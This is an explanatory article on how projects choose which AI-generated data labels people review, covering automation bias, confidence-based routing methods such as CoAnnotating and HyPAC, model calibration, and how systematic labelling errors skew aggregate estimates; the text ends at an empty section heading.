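# Human Review of AI-Generated Annotations: Choosing What People Check and Avoiding Automation Bias

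## How AI labels are made and checked

Data annotation means attaching labels to raw data, such as text, images or recordings, so that people or software can use the data. In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) use the term for tasks such as sorting items into categories, scoring them against a rubric and choosing the better of two AI-generated answers. AI developers train models on labelled data and test them on more of it. Social scientists label speeches, news reports and survey answers to count and compare what they contain.

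Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, now do much of the labelling because they are fast and cheap. Pangakis and Wolken (2024), in *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, labelled about 75,000 texts with OpenAI's GPT-4 for less than $500. A model used this way is called an AI annotator. Some of its labels are wrong, but a project that uses one because it has too many items for people to read will also have too many labels for people to check. The project must therefore choose which labels people review, and make sure that reviewers correct the mistakes in those labels, since people tend to accept a machine's suggestions.

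### How a language model labels data

Annotators work from a codebook, a set of written definitions and rules for choosing each item's label. When the annotator is an LLM, a program sends the codebook and one item in each prompt, asks for an answer in a fixed format and stores the answer as the label. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026), a study of how researchers use human judges to evaluate AI-written text, used GPT-4o-mini this way to extract details from research papers. The program sent the codebook's questions in batches, checked whether each answer had the right type and repeated the extraction up to two more times if the check failed. The researchers then compared the model's answers with hand-made labels for 125 papers and reported AI results only for questions on which the model's accuracy was above 0.75.

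Those hand-made labels served as reference labels, which a project treats as correct when it measures the accuracy of other labels. Researchers also call them gold labels or ground truth, although they are human judgments and can be wrong.

Pangakis and Wolken used reference labels both to improve the prompt and to test the model. After writing the codebook, they had GPT-4 label 250 texts that people had already labelled, studied its errors and revised the prompt. The model then labelled 1,000 new texts, and they used its score on these to judge whether it was good enough for the task. Across 27 tasks from published social science, the median accuracy was 0.85, but on nine of them the model either missed more than half of the texts that belonged in the category or put more wrong texts into it than right ones. Performance also varied widely between tasks that used the same set of texts, so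 a good score on one task did not reliably predict a good score on another.

Models newer than GPT-4 do better by at least one measure, agreement with human annotators. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) gave the same codebooks to 13 LLMs and three people for 14 political science tasks of 100 texts each. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which equals 1 when annotators always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than by chance. On the seven tasks where people agreed most, the average among people was 0.61, and every model except the oldest scored between 0.47 and 0.64 against them. On the other seven tasks, agreement among people fell to 0.28, while those same models scored between 0.29 and 0.44. The three people were Nakamura, Tan and Yean themselves, who worked without training or discussion and acknowledge that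 a trained team would probably have agreed more. Agreement is also limited evidence that labels are correct because, as Harvey and colleagues point out, annotators can all misread the codebook in the same way.

Some projects check the labels automatically before any person sees them. In *AI Annotation Orchestration* (2025), which labelled what tutors said to students, either the same model or a different one checked each label against the rubric and kept or revised it. This may remove some errors, but the project still has to find out how many are left.

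### Three reasons an item is ambiguous

Suppose an AI annotator is labeling forum posts as abusive or not abusive, and its labels for three of them are uncertain. One contains a slur from a dialect that the model handles poorly. Another quotes an insult to condemn it, and the codebook has no rule about quotations. The third is a crude joke between friends, and careful readers disagree about whether it is abusive.

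The model is uncertain about the slur because it lacks knowledge, not because the text is unclear. Machine-learning researchers call this epistemic uncertainty. Human review works well here if the reviewer knows the dialect, because there is a right answer and the reviewer can supply it.

In the quotation example, the problem is that the codebook lacks a rule. A reviewer who labels the post has to invent one, and the next reviewer may invent a different one. It is better to write the missing rule and relabel the affected posts. Nakamura and colleagues tried this on a task with an underspecified codebook, adding clearer definitions, explicit inclusion and exclusion rules, and guidance for mixed cases. Agreement among the three people rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Most of the recent models improved too, though two small older ones got worse with the longer instructions. *Experts Rise Where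 LLMs Disagree* (2026) describes the codebook as the main way to control the quality of LLM labels, but writing a better one is harder without reference labels to test it against. The paper cites an earlier experiment in which 20 people repeatedly revised their prompts without reference labels, and only nine had improved their labelling accuracy after four or more rounds.

Informed people would disagree about how to label the joke even with a good codebook. This is a form of aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from the data, so a better model cannot remove it. *Confidence Estimation in Automatic Short Answer Grading with LLMs* (2026) reports that earlier studies found a strong correlation between aleatoric uncertainty and disagreement among human annotators. A reviewer who changes the joke's label replaces one defensible reading with another. The project would do better to collect labels from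 several people and keep the full distribution, or to decide in advance whose judgment counts.

Other classifications divide the causes of disagreement slightly differently. Aroyo and Welty (2015) traced it to the text, the guidelines and the annotators, a scheme that *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) adopts in part. Harvey and colleagues add items that contain too little information, such as a blurred photograph, where rewriting the instructions will not help. They also report that some managers mistook low agreement for carelessness and refused to pay large numbers of workers, which does not fix an unclear codebook.

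An AI annotator's confidence is a score for how likely its label is to be right, and low confidence means the same as high uncertainty. A low score could come from the slur, the quotation or the joke, and the score alone doesn't show which, but it can point to items that deserve a look. In the tasks where people agreed most, Nakamura and colleagues found that the models matched a given person's label about 89% of the time when the other two people agreed with each other, and about 66% of the time when those two disagreed. The models also disagreed with one another far more on texts that split the people. This pattern may not hold for every kind of judgment. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) found that models could match people's emotion labels without matching how divided people were.

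### Ambiguity and risk

Ambiguity affects how likely a label is to be wrong, while risk is the harm that a wrong label would do. The two can vary independently. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), a theoretical paper on software that reads scanned documents, gives the example of a date. For equally legible scans, an error in the date is a moderate problem if the date only feeds a search index, but a critical one if it sets a legal filing deadline.

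National statistics offices drew the same distinction long before LLMs. They once checked every survey return by hand, and *An overview of statistical data editing* (de Waal, 2008) reports that they spent much of that effort on errors with no noticeable effect on the published figures. In selective editing, staff instead examine only the returns likely to contain influential errors. A simple score for a return is w × |y − ŷ|, where y is the reported value, ŷ the expected value and w the return's weight in the national total. This equals the relative deviation, |y − ŷ|/ŷ, multiplied by the expected contribution, w × ŷ, so a small firm that reports ten times its expected turnover can rank below a large firm that is off by a fifth. The method is still in use. *A Score Function to Prioritize Editing in Household Survey Data* (Forteza and García-Uribe, 2025) presents a machine-learning version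 for surveys of household finances.

### When a check is worth its cost

The argument for selective review fits into one inequality. Let p be the chance that the AI label is wrong, L the harm if a wrong label stands, d the chance that a reviewer corrects a wrong label, and c the cost of the check, in the same units as L. Accepting the label without a check costs p × L on average. Checking it costs c, plus the harm from errors that the reviewer misses, which is p × (1 − d) × L. Subtract one from the other, and the check is worth making when

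p × L × d > c.

The paper on financial documents derives the same condition in another form. If q is the chance that the label is right and r is the chance that an error remains after review, review is worthwhile when q < 1 − r − c/L. (Substituting q = 1 − p and r = p × (1 − d) gives the version above.) No single confidence threshold therefore suits all items. A high-stakes item may merit a check even at 95% confidence, while a trivial one may never merit one.

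In current work on AI annotation, routing means deciding item by item whether the AI label stands or a person labels the item. Routing on confidence goes back to a rule that Chow published in 1970 for classifiers that may decline to answer. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example with two possible labels, in which the penalty for declining is a fifth of the penalty for an error. The classifier should answer "positive" when the probability of that label is above 0.8, answer "negative" when it is below 0.2, and decline to answer in between. *Removable Defects* (2026) concludes that the threshold is "an economic quantity, not an engineering constant" and has to change when the stakes do. Routing on confidence depends on calibration, the match between stated confidence and the share of labels that are right at that confidence. If only 70%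 of the labels marked "90% sure" are right, the error rate is 30%, three times the 10% that the stated confidence implies.

Chow's rule assigns a fixed penalty to handing an item to a reviewer and has no separate term for reviewer mistakes, which matter a great deal in human review. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested having one AI model check another's drafts. A full check took 27 minutes and a missed error lost 600, so checking saved time when more than 4.5% of drafts contained an error. Full checks caught every planted error in that test. If a reviewer caught only half of the errors, the break-even point would double to 9%.

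*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates checks on payments under SNAP, the American food assistance programme. In the base case, the AI flags 80% of the errors it can detect, and reviewers correct 80% of the real errors it flags. Flagged cases are not reviewed again, so any error that reviewers fail to correct remains. Lowering either rate to 60% worsened the results by almost the same amount. With AI-guided review alone, 17 jurisdictions reached the target in both cases. When staff also carried out ordinary review of the unflagged cases, 25 reached it with the lower detection rate and 24 with the lower correction rate.

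Ambiguity tends to raise p and lower d together, so the items that most need a check are often those on which a reviewer is least reliable. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) found that people were roughly nine times more likely to mislabel ambiguous items, judged against the consensus. The figure is probably somewhat inflated, since the paper identified ambiguous items from the pattern of the labels themselves. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) state in *Human-AI Complementarity* that routing items to people improves on the AI's accuracy only if people do better than the AI on the items they receive.

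Reviewers can also make labels worse. Accepting a wrong AI label is undercorrection, and rejecting a right one is overcorrection. The inequality leaves out overcorrection, which is reasonable when p is high but not when p is low. If 50 of 1,000 labels are wrong, reviewers who fix half of the errors and spoil 3% of the right labels will correct 25 labels and spoil 28 or 29.

In an invented example, an AI annotator labels 10,000 items and gets 1,000 wrong, so its accuracy is 90%. The project has the budget for people to check 1,000 items. If it picks them at random, they will contain about 100 errors, and perfect reviewers would raise accuracy to 91%. If it instead picks the 1,000 items with the lowest confidence, and these contain 400 errors, perfect reviewers would raise accuracy to 94%. But if the reviewers accept half of those 400 wrong labels, they fix only 200, and accuracy reaches 92%.

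Even so, poor reviewers with well-chosen items fix twice as many errors as perfect reviewers with random ones. But they fix only half as many as perfect reviewers would with the same items, and to make up the difference through selection alone, the project would have to choose 1,000 items containing 800 errors. Persuading reviewers to check more carefully may well be easier. The other 600 errors are in the 9,000 items that nobody checked, including some that the AI labelled with high confidence. To learn how many there are, the project needs a random audit, in which people label items drawn by chance from the whole collection.

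Selecting the items for which a model's uncertainty is highest is a technique from active learning, a branch of machine learning that aims to train models with fewer labels. *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (2026) cites Lewis and Gale's 1994 paper on training text classifiers and a 2009 survey by Settles. In standard active learning, the human label is used to train the model and is assumed to be correct. Human review of AI labels uses the same selection method for a different purpose, and reviewers now often see the model's label before giving their own.

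### Automation bias and anchoring

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated suggestion without enough checking, even when it is wrong. The research began in aviation, where computers had taken over much of the flight monitoring. In *Automation Bias*, a study of pilots in computerised cockpits, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues traced it to a mental shortcut in which people rely on the machine's cues instead of watching the instruments and thinking the situation through themselves. They distinguished omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the machine gave no warning, from commission errors, in which a person follows a wrong instruction from the machine despite having the means to check it.

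In *Automation*, a report for NASA, the psychologist Linda Skitka measured how often people miss events that a computer aid fails to announce and how often they follow its wrong recommendations. Eighty students flew a simple simulator while watching gauges and a map, and half of them had an aid that announced events and recommended responses. The aid was right 94% of the time, and the students who had it knew that it could fail and that the other instruments were always accurate. On six occasions the aid failed to announce an event, and those students missed an average of 2.44 of the six events, compared with 0.18 for the students without an aid. On six other occasions the aid recommended something that the instruments contradicted. The students followed it an average of 3.92 times, and only one student never followed it.

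The students underestimated the aid's accuracy, putting it at about 82%, so blind faith does not explain the result. Students who had the aid responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. An aid can therefore raise overall performance while making people much worse at catching its mistakes, and catching mistakes is the whole job of someone who reviews AI labels. The review article *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concluded that automation bias affects both experts and novices and that training or instructions cannot prevent it.

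Both kinds of error also occur in annotation. A reviewer who approves a wrong AI label makes a commission error. A team that checks only low-confidence items and assumes the rest are fine because nothing flagged them risks omission errors.

Anchoring is the influence of a first suggestion on a later judgment. It is broader than automation bias because the suggestion can come from a colleague as well as a machine. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) credits the concept to a 1974 paper by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. Anchoring and automation bias are hard to separate in practice. A reviewer may keep an AI label because they trust the system, or because it was the first answer they saw and nothing in the item was clear enough to change their mind.

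### Assisted review and blind labelling

The extent of these effects depends on what the reviewer sees. In assisted review, a person judges an item while looking at the AI's label or other AI output, such as an explanation. In blind labelling, the person sees the item and the codebook but no AI label, and the project later compares the person's label with the AI's.

Assisted review is usually quicker, since confirming a label takes less effort than producing one, but the remaining errors are not independent. Beck and colleagues cite research in which errors from assisted annotation were more systematic than those of people working alone, which tended to be random. They also warn against judging assisted review by how often reviewers agree. Reviewers who saw the same suggestion may agree because of it, which makes the labels look better than they are. For the same reason, labels from assisted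 review are a doubtful reference for evaluating the model that supplied the suggestions.

Direct comparisons of assisted and blind labelling are often small. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two annotators checked an LLM's sentiment and emotion labels on 40 text fragments, and their agreement with each other and with the model was between 70% and 80%. When they worked without the model's labels, agreement fell slightly and the work took about 50% longer. With only two annotators and no independent reference labels, the comparison cannot show which set of labels was more accurate, although the small drop might suggest that the AI labels had little influence. The extra time is more useful because it directly raises c in the inequality. A fixed budget that pays for 1,000 assisted checks pays for only about 670 blind ones, so blind labelling has to correct about 1.5 times as large a share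 of the wrong labels it checks to fix the same number of errors.

A project can also combine the two by asking reviewers for their own label first and then showing them the AI's. Jain and colleagues cite experiments in which deciding first reduced over-reliance on the AI's advice.

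## Sending uncertain items to people: CoAnnotating and HyPAC

The simplest form of selective review ranks items by the AI annotator's uncertainty and gives people the most uncertain ones. *CoAnnotating* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2023) tested this with gpt-3.5-turbo, an early ChatGPT model. *HyPAC* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) added a second model and a limit on the share of wrong labels. In both designs, people label their items without seeing the AI's labels, so automation bias does not arise. The result depends mainly on how well the uncertainty scores identify the AI's errors.

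### Two ways to measure uncertainty

CoAnnotating's first measure of uncertainty uses the model's self-reported confidence. The program asks the model about the same item several times in different wording, requests a confidence score between 0 and 1 each time, and subtracts the average score from 1. If the model gives scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 1.0, the uncertainty is 0.1.

The other measure disregards the model's opinion of itself and checks whether its answer survives rewording. Li and colleagues wrote seven kinds of prompt. They included a plain instruction, a paraphrase of it, a true-or-false question, a multiple-choice question and a leading question that proposes an answer and asks whether the model agrees. The seven answers are then summarised by their entropy:

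u = −Σ p(c) × ln p(c)

Here p(c) is the share of answers that gave label c, and the sum runs over the labels that appeared. Seven identical answers give an entropy of 0, a six-to-one split gives about 0.41, and a four-to-three split gives about 0.68. If the model avoids the question, for example by replying that it cannot determine the category, the program treats the reply as an extra label, which usually raises the entropy.

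The program then sorts the items by uncertainty and assigns a fixed share to the model, starting with the least uncertain, and the rest to people. The model's final label for each item is its majority answer across the prompts. The uncertainty scores do not determine how large the model's share should be, so Li and colleagues recommend trying several shares on pilot data, plotting quality against cost, and choosing a point that fits the budget.

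### What CoAnnotating found

Li and colleagues used six existing datasets and cut the larger ones to about 1,000 training items. For each way of splitting the labelling between ChatGPT and people, they trained a small classifier on the combined labels and measured its macro F1 on test data. Macro F1 gives rare and common categories equal weight and has a maximum of 100. The results below are for splits in which ChatGPT labelled 40% of the items.

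| Task | All labels from people | 40% chosen at random | 40% chosen by self-reported confidence | 40% chosen by entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (AG News) | 88.2 | 85.8 | 84.9 | 88.2 |
| Question types (TREC) | 92.1 | 86.1 | 87.2 | 87.4 |
| Paraphrases (MRPC) | 83.4 | 74.4 | 77.8 | 79.8 |
| Changes in word meaning (TempoWiC) | 57.5 | 53.2 | 55.9 | 56.9 |
| Stance on abortion | 60.2 | 53.6 | 54.8 | 55.1 |
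| Conversations that turn hostile | 71.3 | 54.5 | 62.6 | 64.2 |

Entropy did best on all six tasks, although its advantage over random choice was statistically significant on only three, at the lenient 10% level. The largest gain was 21%, on word meaning, when ChatGPT labelled 60% of the items. One exception was question types, where entropy did slightly worse than random choice at the same 60% share.

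Selecting items carefully did not always make ChatGPT's labels good enough. A project labeling news topics could cut its costs by about a third with no loss of quality. For stance and hostile conversations, however, scores fell whatever share of the items Li and colleagues gave to ChatGPT, even when it labeled only the 20% on which its answers were most consistent.

Self-reported confidence was the weaker measure because it barely varied. On news topics, 94.3% of the scores fell between 0.8 and 1. On paraphrases, items with higher confidence matched the reference labels less often. Repeating one prompt also helped little because ChatGPT usually gave the same answer each time, whereas rewording the prompt exposed its uncertainty. Entropy still cannot reveal a mistake that the model repeats under every wording, though a different model might give another answer.

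The high-entropy items had different kinds of problems. In one, ChatGPT failed to compare the wind speeds in two weather reports, an error any careful reader could correct. In another, it chose business for a story about the phone company Sprint launching a video-streaming phone, while the reference label was science and technology. The second case looks like a gap in the codebook, but CoAnnotating would send both items to a person.

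### How HyPAC sets its thresholds

With CoAnnotating, a project chooses how much work to give the model and then finds out what quality it gets. HyPAC instead lets the project set the largest error rate it will tolerate, then looks for the cheapest division of work that stays within that limit. It extends the method in *Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic, 2025), which uses one model, one group of experts and one uncertainty threshold.

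HyPAC has three sources of labels. A fast model answers directly, a "thinking" model writes out its reasoning first and costs more, and a human expert costs the most. Each item has an uncertainty score U between 0 and 1, and two thresholds, u₁ and u₂, decide who labels it:

- the fast model, if U is at most u₁
- the thinking model, if U is above u₁ but no higher than u₂
- a person, if U is above u₂.

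Raising either threshold moves items to a cheaper source, which tends to add errors. To estimate these errors, the project draws a random calibration sample from its data and obtains reference labels for it. (In the experiments, each sampled item had a 90% chance of receiving a label, and weighting corrected for the missing labels.) For each pair of thresholds on a grid, the program calculates the share of the sample that would have received a wrong label, counting items sent to a person as correct.

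An error rate measured on a sample can be too low by luck, so HyPAC adds a safety margin. The upper bound on the error is

B = e + z × s/√n

where e is the error rate in the sample, n the number of calibration items and s the standard deviation of the errors, which is √(e × (1 − e)) when every item has a reference label and each AI label is simply right or wrong. For 95% confidence, z is 1.645. The program discards every pair of thresholds whose bound exceeds the tolerance and picks the cheapest of those that remain.

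Suppose the tolerance is 5% and a pair of thresholds gives an error rate of 3% in the sample, so that s is about 0.171. With 500 calibration labels, the margin is 1.645 × 0.171/√500, or about 1.3 percentage points, so the bound is 4.3% and the pair passes. With 100 labels, the margin grows to 2.8 points, the bound is 5.8% and the same pair fails. The pair needs about 200 labels to pass. A project with a small calibration sample therefore has to send more items to people, even if its models are just as good.

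Without the margin, a project that chose thresholds with a sample error right at its tolerance could expect to exceed that tolerance on new items about half the time. Zeng and colleagues compared HyPAC with a simplified version of CoAnnotating that picked the thresholds with the lowest annotation cost among those that kept average error in the sample within 5%. Its error on new items exceeded 5% in all three benchmarks they show. This supports using the margin but doesn't test the original CoAnnotating, which had no error target.

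### The guarantee and its proof

In symbols, HyPAC's guarantee is

P(R(u₁, u₂) ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − α

where R is the true average error rate with the chosen thresholds, ε the tolerance and α the accepted chance of failure. With both set to 5%, it means that if a project repeated the whole procedure with fresh calibration samples, at least 95% of the repetitions would choose thresholds with a true error rate of 5% or less. It does not mean that each label has a 95% chance of being right.

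The guarantee holds however poor the uncertainty scores are. If they are useless, the calibration sample contains many errors at every threshold and nearly everything goes to people, which raises the cost of annotation but doesn't add errors. However, the formula for B relies on a normal approximation that is reliable only for large samples, and Zeng and colleagues found that in occasional cases the error exceeded the tolerance more often than it should. They tested bounds that are valid for samples of any size, but these saved less. The proof also assumes that the thinking model is at least as accurate as the fast one at every level of uncertainty, which is a stronger condition than being more accurate overall.

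Searching over two thresholds may also weaken the guarantee. With one threshold, every looser setting is riskier than the one before, and Candès and colleagues use this ordering to show that trying many settings does not weaken the guarantee. Pairs of thresholds have no such order. For example, neither (0.2, 0.6) nor (0.3, 0.5) is looser than the other. The search therefore has several separate chances to pick a bad pair that looked good by luck. The proof in *HyPAC* treats the pairs as a single sequence and does not account for these extra chances. The true chance of failure may be somewhat above 5%, though probably not by much, since the bounds for neighbouring pairs tend to rise and fall together.

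### What HyPAC saved

Zeng and colleagues tested HyPAC on exam questions, mathematics problems, logic puzzles and programming tasks, mainly with two small Qwen models of 4 billion parameters each. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, HyPAC cost 78.51% less than having experts label everything, with an average error of 4.00%. The one-threshold method saved 70.85% with the fast model and 67.20% with the thinking model. On the exam questions, adding the thinking model made almost no difference. HyPAC saved 49.40%, compared with 48.97% for the fast model and experts alone.

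On MATH-500, the thinking model was right on 96% of the problems by itself, so a project that used it for everything would have had about the same average error without any experts. The experts added assurance. The thinking model alone would not have passed the test, because an observed error of 4% on 270 calibration labels gives a bound of about 6%.

The saving also leaves out the calibration labels. Zeng and colleagues used 300 of the 500 problems for calibration, about 270 of them with reference labels, and calculated the saving on the other 200. Over all 500, the saving falls to about 36%. The cost of 270 labels would be negligible for a project with 100,000 items, but a small project might spend most of its budget on calibration. Zeng and colleagues also assumed that each expert label cost as much as 32,768 tokens of model output, the longest answer the models could give, and no one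 was paid to label anything.

Savings were much lower with weaker models. With two Llama-based 8-billion-parameter models, HyPAC saved about 10% on MATH-500 but cost 20% more than experts alone on the logic puzzles. The models solved only 13% and 35% of the puzzles, so the project paid for their attempts and then sent nearly all the puzzles to experts.

Zeng and colleagues also compared two uncertainty scores. The logit-based score is 1 minus the average probability that the model assigned to each token (a word or part of a word) in its answer. The verbalised score is 1 minus the model's stated confidence, averaged over ten requests. On the programming tasks, HyPAC saved 86% with the logit-based score and 71% with the verbalised one. On the hardest mathematics problems, it saved 73% and 71% respectively. The logit-based score was also better calibrated on three of the four datasets for which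 Zeng and colleagues plotted both.

*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) similarly reports that small models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) offers a partial explanation. The internal activity of the models it studied contained well-calibrated information about their own accuracy, but in a part almost unrelated to the part that represents stated confidence.

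### Errors that an average can hide

HyPAC limits the average error on data like the calibration sample, so the error within a small group of items can be much higher. Suppose 500 of 10,000 forum posts are in a dialect, and the AI annotator mislabels 300 of those and 190 of the others. The overall error is 4.9%, within a 5% tolerance, but the error on the dialect posts is 60%. Routing would not necessarily send these posts to people, because the model may label them with high confidence.

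Candès and colleagues describe an extreme version, in which a model is confident but always wrong on one group of items, and unsure but always right on another. Experts then spend their time on the second group, where they have nothing to correct. The proposed remedy is to label a small sample, compare the model's uncertainty with its actual error rate in each group, and adjust the scores. This works if the project knows which groups to check and has enough labels from each. A random audit may still find errors in groups that nobody thought to check.

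Data can also change after calibration. Zeng and colleagues tested this by calibrating image classifiers on ordinary photographs, then having them label versions with altered brightness. The error stayed below 5% even at the most severe setting, but the saving fell from 41% at the mildest setting to 21% at the most severe. The classifiers evidently became less confident as the images got harder. A language model might not do the same when, for example, a new slang term appears.

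The experiments also contain no human mistakes, because the "human" labels were the benchmarks' own answers. CoAnnotating likewise took its human labels from the datasets and treated them as correct. In a real project, if people label 30% of the items and get a tenth of those wrong, the overall error rises by three percentage points, for example from 4% to 7%. People also receive the items the models found hardest, and Google DeepMind's fact-checking experiment shows that they can't be assumed to be accurate on such items.

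### A guarantee of agreement with people

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, developed a related guarantee for AI judges, models that compare two texts and choose the better one. Such comparisons often have no right answer, so the guarantee concerns agreement with the majority of human annotators. For a target of 90%, it is

P(judge agrees with people | confidence ≥ λ) ≥ 0.9

where λ is the confidence threshold, and the method finds a suitable λ in at least 90% of calibration samples.

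The condition after the vertical bar makes this stricter than HyPAC's guarantee in one respect. HyPAC averages error over all items, including the ones people label, which count as error-free. If people label 40% of the items, an overall error rate of 5% allows 8.3% of the AI's labels to be wrong. Jung and colleagues count only the items that the AI judges, so the items people label cannot lower the error rate.

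They also search for a threshold more cautiously. They start with a very strict one, such as 0.999, and calculate an exact upper limit on the rate of disagreement. They then lower the threshold step by step and stop before the limit exceeds the tolerance. Small samples are again a problem. Even if the judge and the people never disagree, at least 22 calibration items have to clear the threshold before the limit falls below 10%.

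Jung and colleagues arranged three judges from cheapest to most expensive, sending each judge's low-confidence items to the next, and repeated the test on 1,000 random splits of a set of summaries. This arrangement met the 90% target in 90.8% of the splits. GPT-4 never met the target when it judged every item, and met it in 42% of the splits when it judged only items on which its confidence was at least 90%. Setting GPT-4's threshold from the observed agreement, with no safety margin, met the target in 47.5% of the splits, close to the 50% one would expect.

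To measure confidence, they had the model imitate five annotators, using five examples of each person's choices, and averaged the results. On a benchmark of chatbot answers, this more than halved GPT-4's expected calibration error, from 0.217 to 0.095. Expected calibration error sorts labels into bands by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bands, so 0 is ideal. When the choices in the examples were random, the error still fell to 0.113. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from varying the prompt, as in CoAnnotating, rather than from imitating particular people.

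To meet the target, the judges left 44% of the summary comparisons undecided. For a set of chatbot conversations, Jung and colleagues collected three to five human judgments per item. On average, 81.5% of people chose the majority answer on the items the judges left undecided, compared with 90.2% on the others. People also disagreed more about the undecided items, so sending each one to a single reviewer would not settle it.

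The method also relies on agreement rising with confidence, which does not always happen. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that this relationship weakens when a judge has to pick the best of many texts, because its probability is spread over more options. The paper's solution first cuts the options to a short list that very probably contains the human choice, then lets the judge pick from that list only if the judge is confident enough. Codebooks with dozens of categories might have the same problem.

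### How well calibrated current models are

Ibrahim and Zaki provide the most relevant recent evidence in *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026). They asked 19 LLMs for labels and confidence scores on 15 tasks, such as identifying emotion, politeness and political ideology. The table shows some of their results, each the median across tasks.

| Model | Expected calibration error | Items with confidence of at least 0.9 | Accuracy on those items |
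|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.066 | 26% | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.073 | 19% | 95% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.167 | 19% | 85% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.233 | 71% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.233 | 76% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.333 | 86% | 64% |

The best models can now state their confidence fairly accurately, which gpt-3.5-turbo could not, but others are still badly overconfident. If a project accepted every label that GPT-5.6 Luna gave a confidence of at least 0.9, people would check only 14% of the items on a typical task, and more than a third of the accepted labels would be wrong. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the OpenAI and Google models, which ran with little reasoning. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5 was better calibrated when it reasoned more.

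*ConfidenceBench* scores models' stated confidence on 200 multiple-choice questions. It uses the Brier score, the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and guessing at random with 25% confidence scores 0.1875. The 15 models ranged from 0.103 to 0.367, and five did worse than random guessing. Some of those five answered reasonably accurately, so a model's accuracy is a poor guide to whether its confidence can be used to decide which items to send to people.

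CoAnnotating and HyPAC also need confidence scores that rank right labels above wrong ones, which good calibration does not guarantee. A model that gives every label a confidence of 60% and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its scores cannot separate right labels from wrong ones. Ibrahim and Zaki found something close to this in a very small open model. It had a lower calibration error than most of the LLMs, but its confidence scores were almost useless for ranking its answers. HyPAC's calibration sample can correct for confidence that is consistently too high, but not for confidence that is unrelated to accuracy.

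The choice of score is often limited. None of the 19 services that Ibrahim and Zaki used returned usable token probabilities, so a project that relies on these services has to use stated confidence or variation in answers across prompts instead of HyPAC's logit-based score. Logit-based scores may also have a smaller advantage with the best current models, because *HyPAC* measured that advantage on small models, whose stated confidence is especially poor.

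A model's calibration on one task is a poor guide to its calibration on another. Ibrahim and Zaki also tested Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each permitted label instead of writing text. They expected its calibration to be worst on Indian English dialect, but it was better there than on most other tasks. On empathy in peer-support conversations, Jev gave at least 0.9 confidence to 78% of the items but was right on only 38% of those, about the same as its accuracy on the whole task. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) similarly found that all the LLM judges it tested were confident when assessing prose without a reference text, but their accuracy was close to chance.

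A calibration sample from the empathy task would reveal this, because the bound would fail at almost every threshold and nearly all the items would go to people. A sample drawn from many tasks might miss it, since good results on the easier tasks could keep the average error within the tolerance.

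## Estimating totals from AI labels: why confident labels need checking too

HyPAC limits the share of wrong labels, which is sensible when each label matters by itself, for example when a moderator uses it to decide whether to remove a post. Many projects instead combine the labels to count abusive posts, average ratings, or run a regression to see whether abuse rose after a change in the rules. For these purposes, the direction of the errors matters more than their number. If an AI annotator misses 180 abusive posts and flags 180 harmless ones, 360 labels are wrong but the count is right. If it misses 360 and flags no harmless ones, the count is 360 too low.

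Suppose a project has 10,000 forum posts, of which 2,000 are abusive. People check the 1,000 posts on which the AI annotator is least confident and correct every mistake. Of the other 9,000 labels, 360 (4%) are wrong, all of them on abusive posts labelled harmless. The project therefore counts 1,640 abusive posts, 18% too few. Only 3.6% of the final labels are wrong, so the project would meet a 5% error tolerance, and nothing in the checked posts reveals the problem. Collecting 100,000 posts instead would still leave the count 18% too low, but the usual margin of error, which reflects only chance, would shrink and make the wrong figure look more certain.

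### Errors that point the same way

Confident errors often have a common cause, such as a slang term that the model does not recognise as an insult, so the model repeats the mistake on every similar item. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) describes an extreme case in a collection of 400,000 labelled documents. Nobody had specified the boundaries between some categories, and the resulting errors ran in the same direction throughout the collection. A model trained on these labels learned the mistakes and predicted the wrong labels with high confidence. Software that looks for errors by comparing labels with a model's predictions therefore failed, and the paper concludes that only human review could establish the error rate.

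LLM annotators have consistent biases too. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) warns that a lenient model makes an online community look safer than it is, while one that favours neutral labels makes public opinion look less polarised. These biases differ between models, so a researcher who switches models halfway through a project could reverse a finding without changing the analysis.

How much a given error matters depends partly on how common the category is. If θ is the true share of items in the category, r the share of those that the AI catches and f the share of other items that it flags by mistake, the AI will report a share of

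r × θ + f × (1 − θ).

Suppose 0.5% of posts break a rule, and the AI catches 90% of them but also flags 1% of the acceptable posts. It would flag about 1.4% of all posts, nearly three times the true share. Catching every violation would push the estimate slightly higher, to about 1.5%. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) also finds that false alarms cause most of the error for rare violations. Misses can matter more when the category is more common. In *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026), 13% of the job postings had the feature being studied, and the AI missed 55% of those. Removing the misses eliminated all the bias in the study's estimate, but removing the false alarms did not reduce it.

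### Wrong conclusions from uncorrected labels

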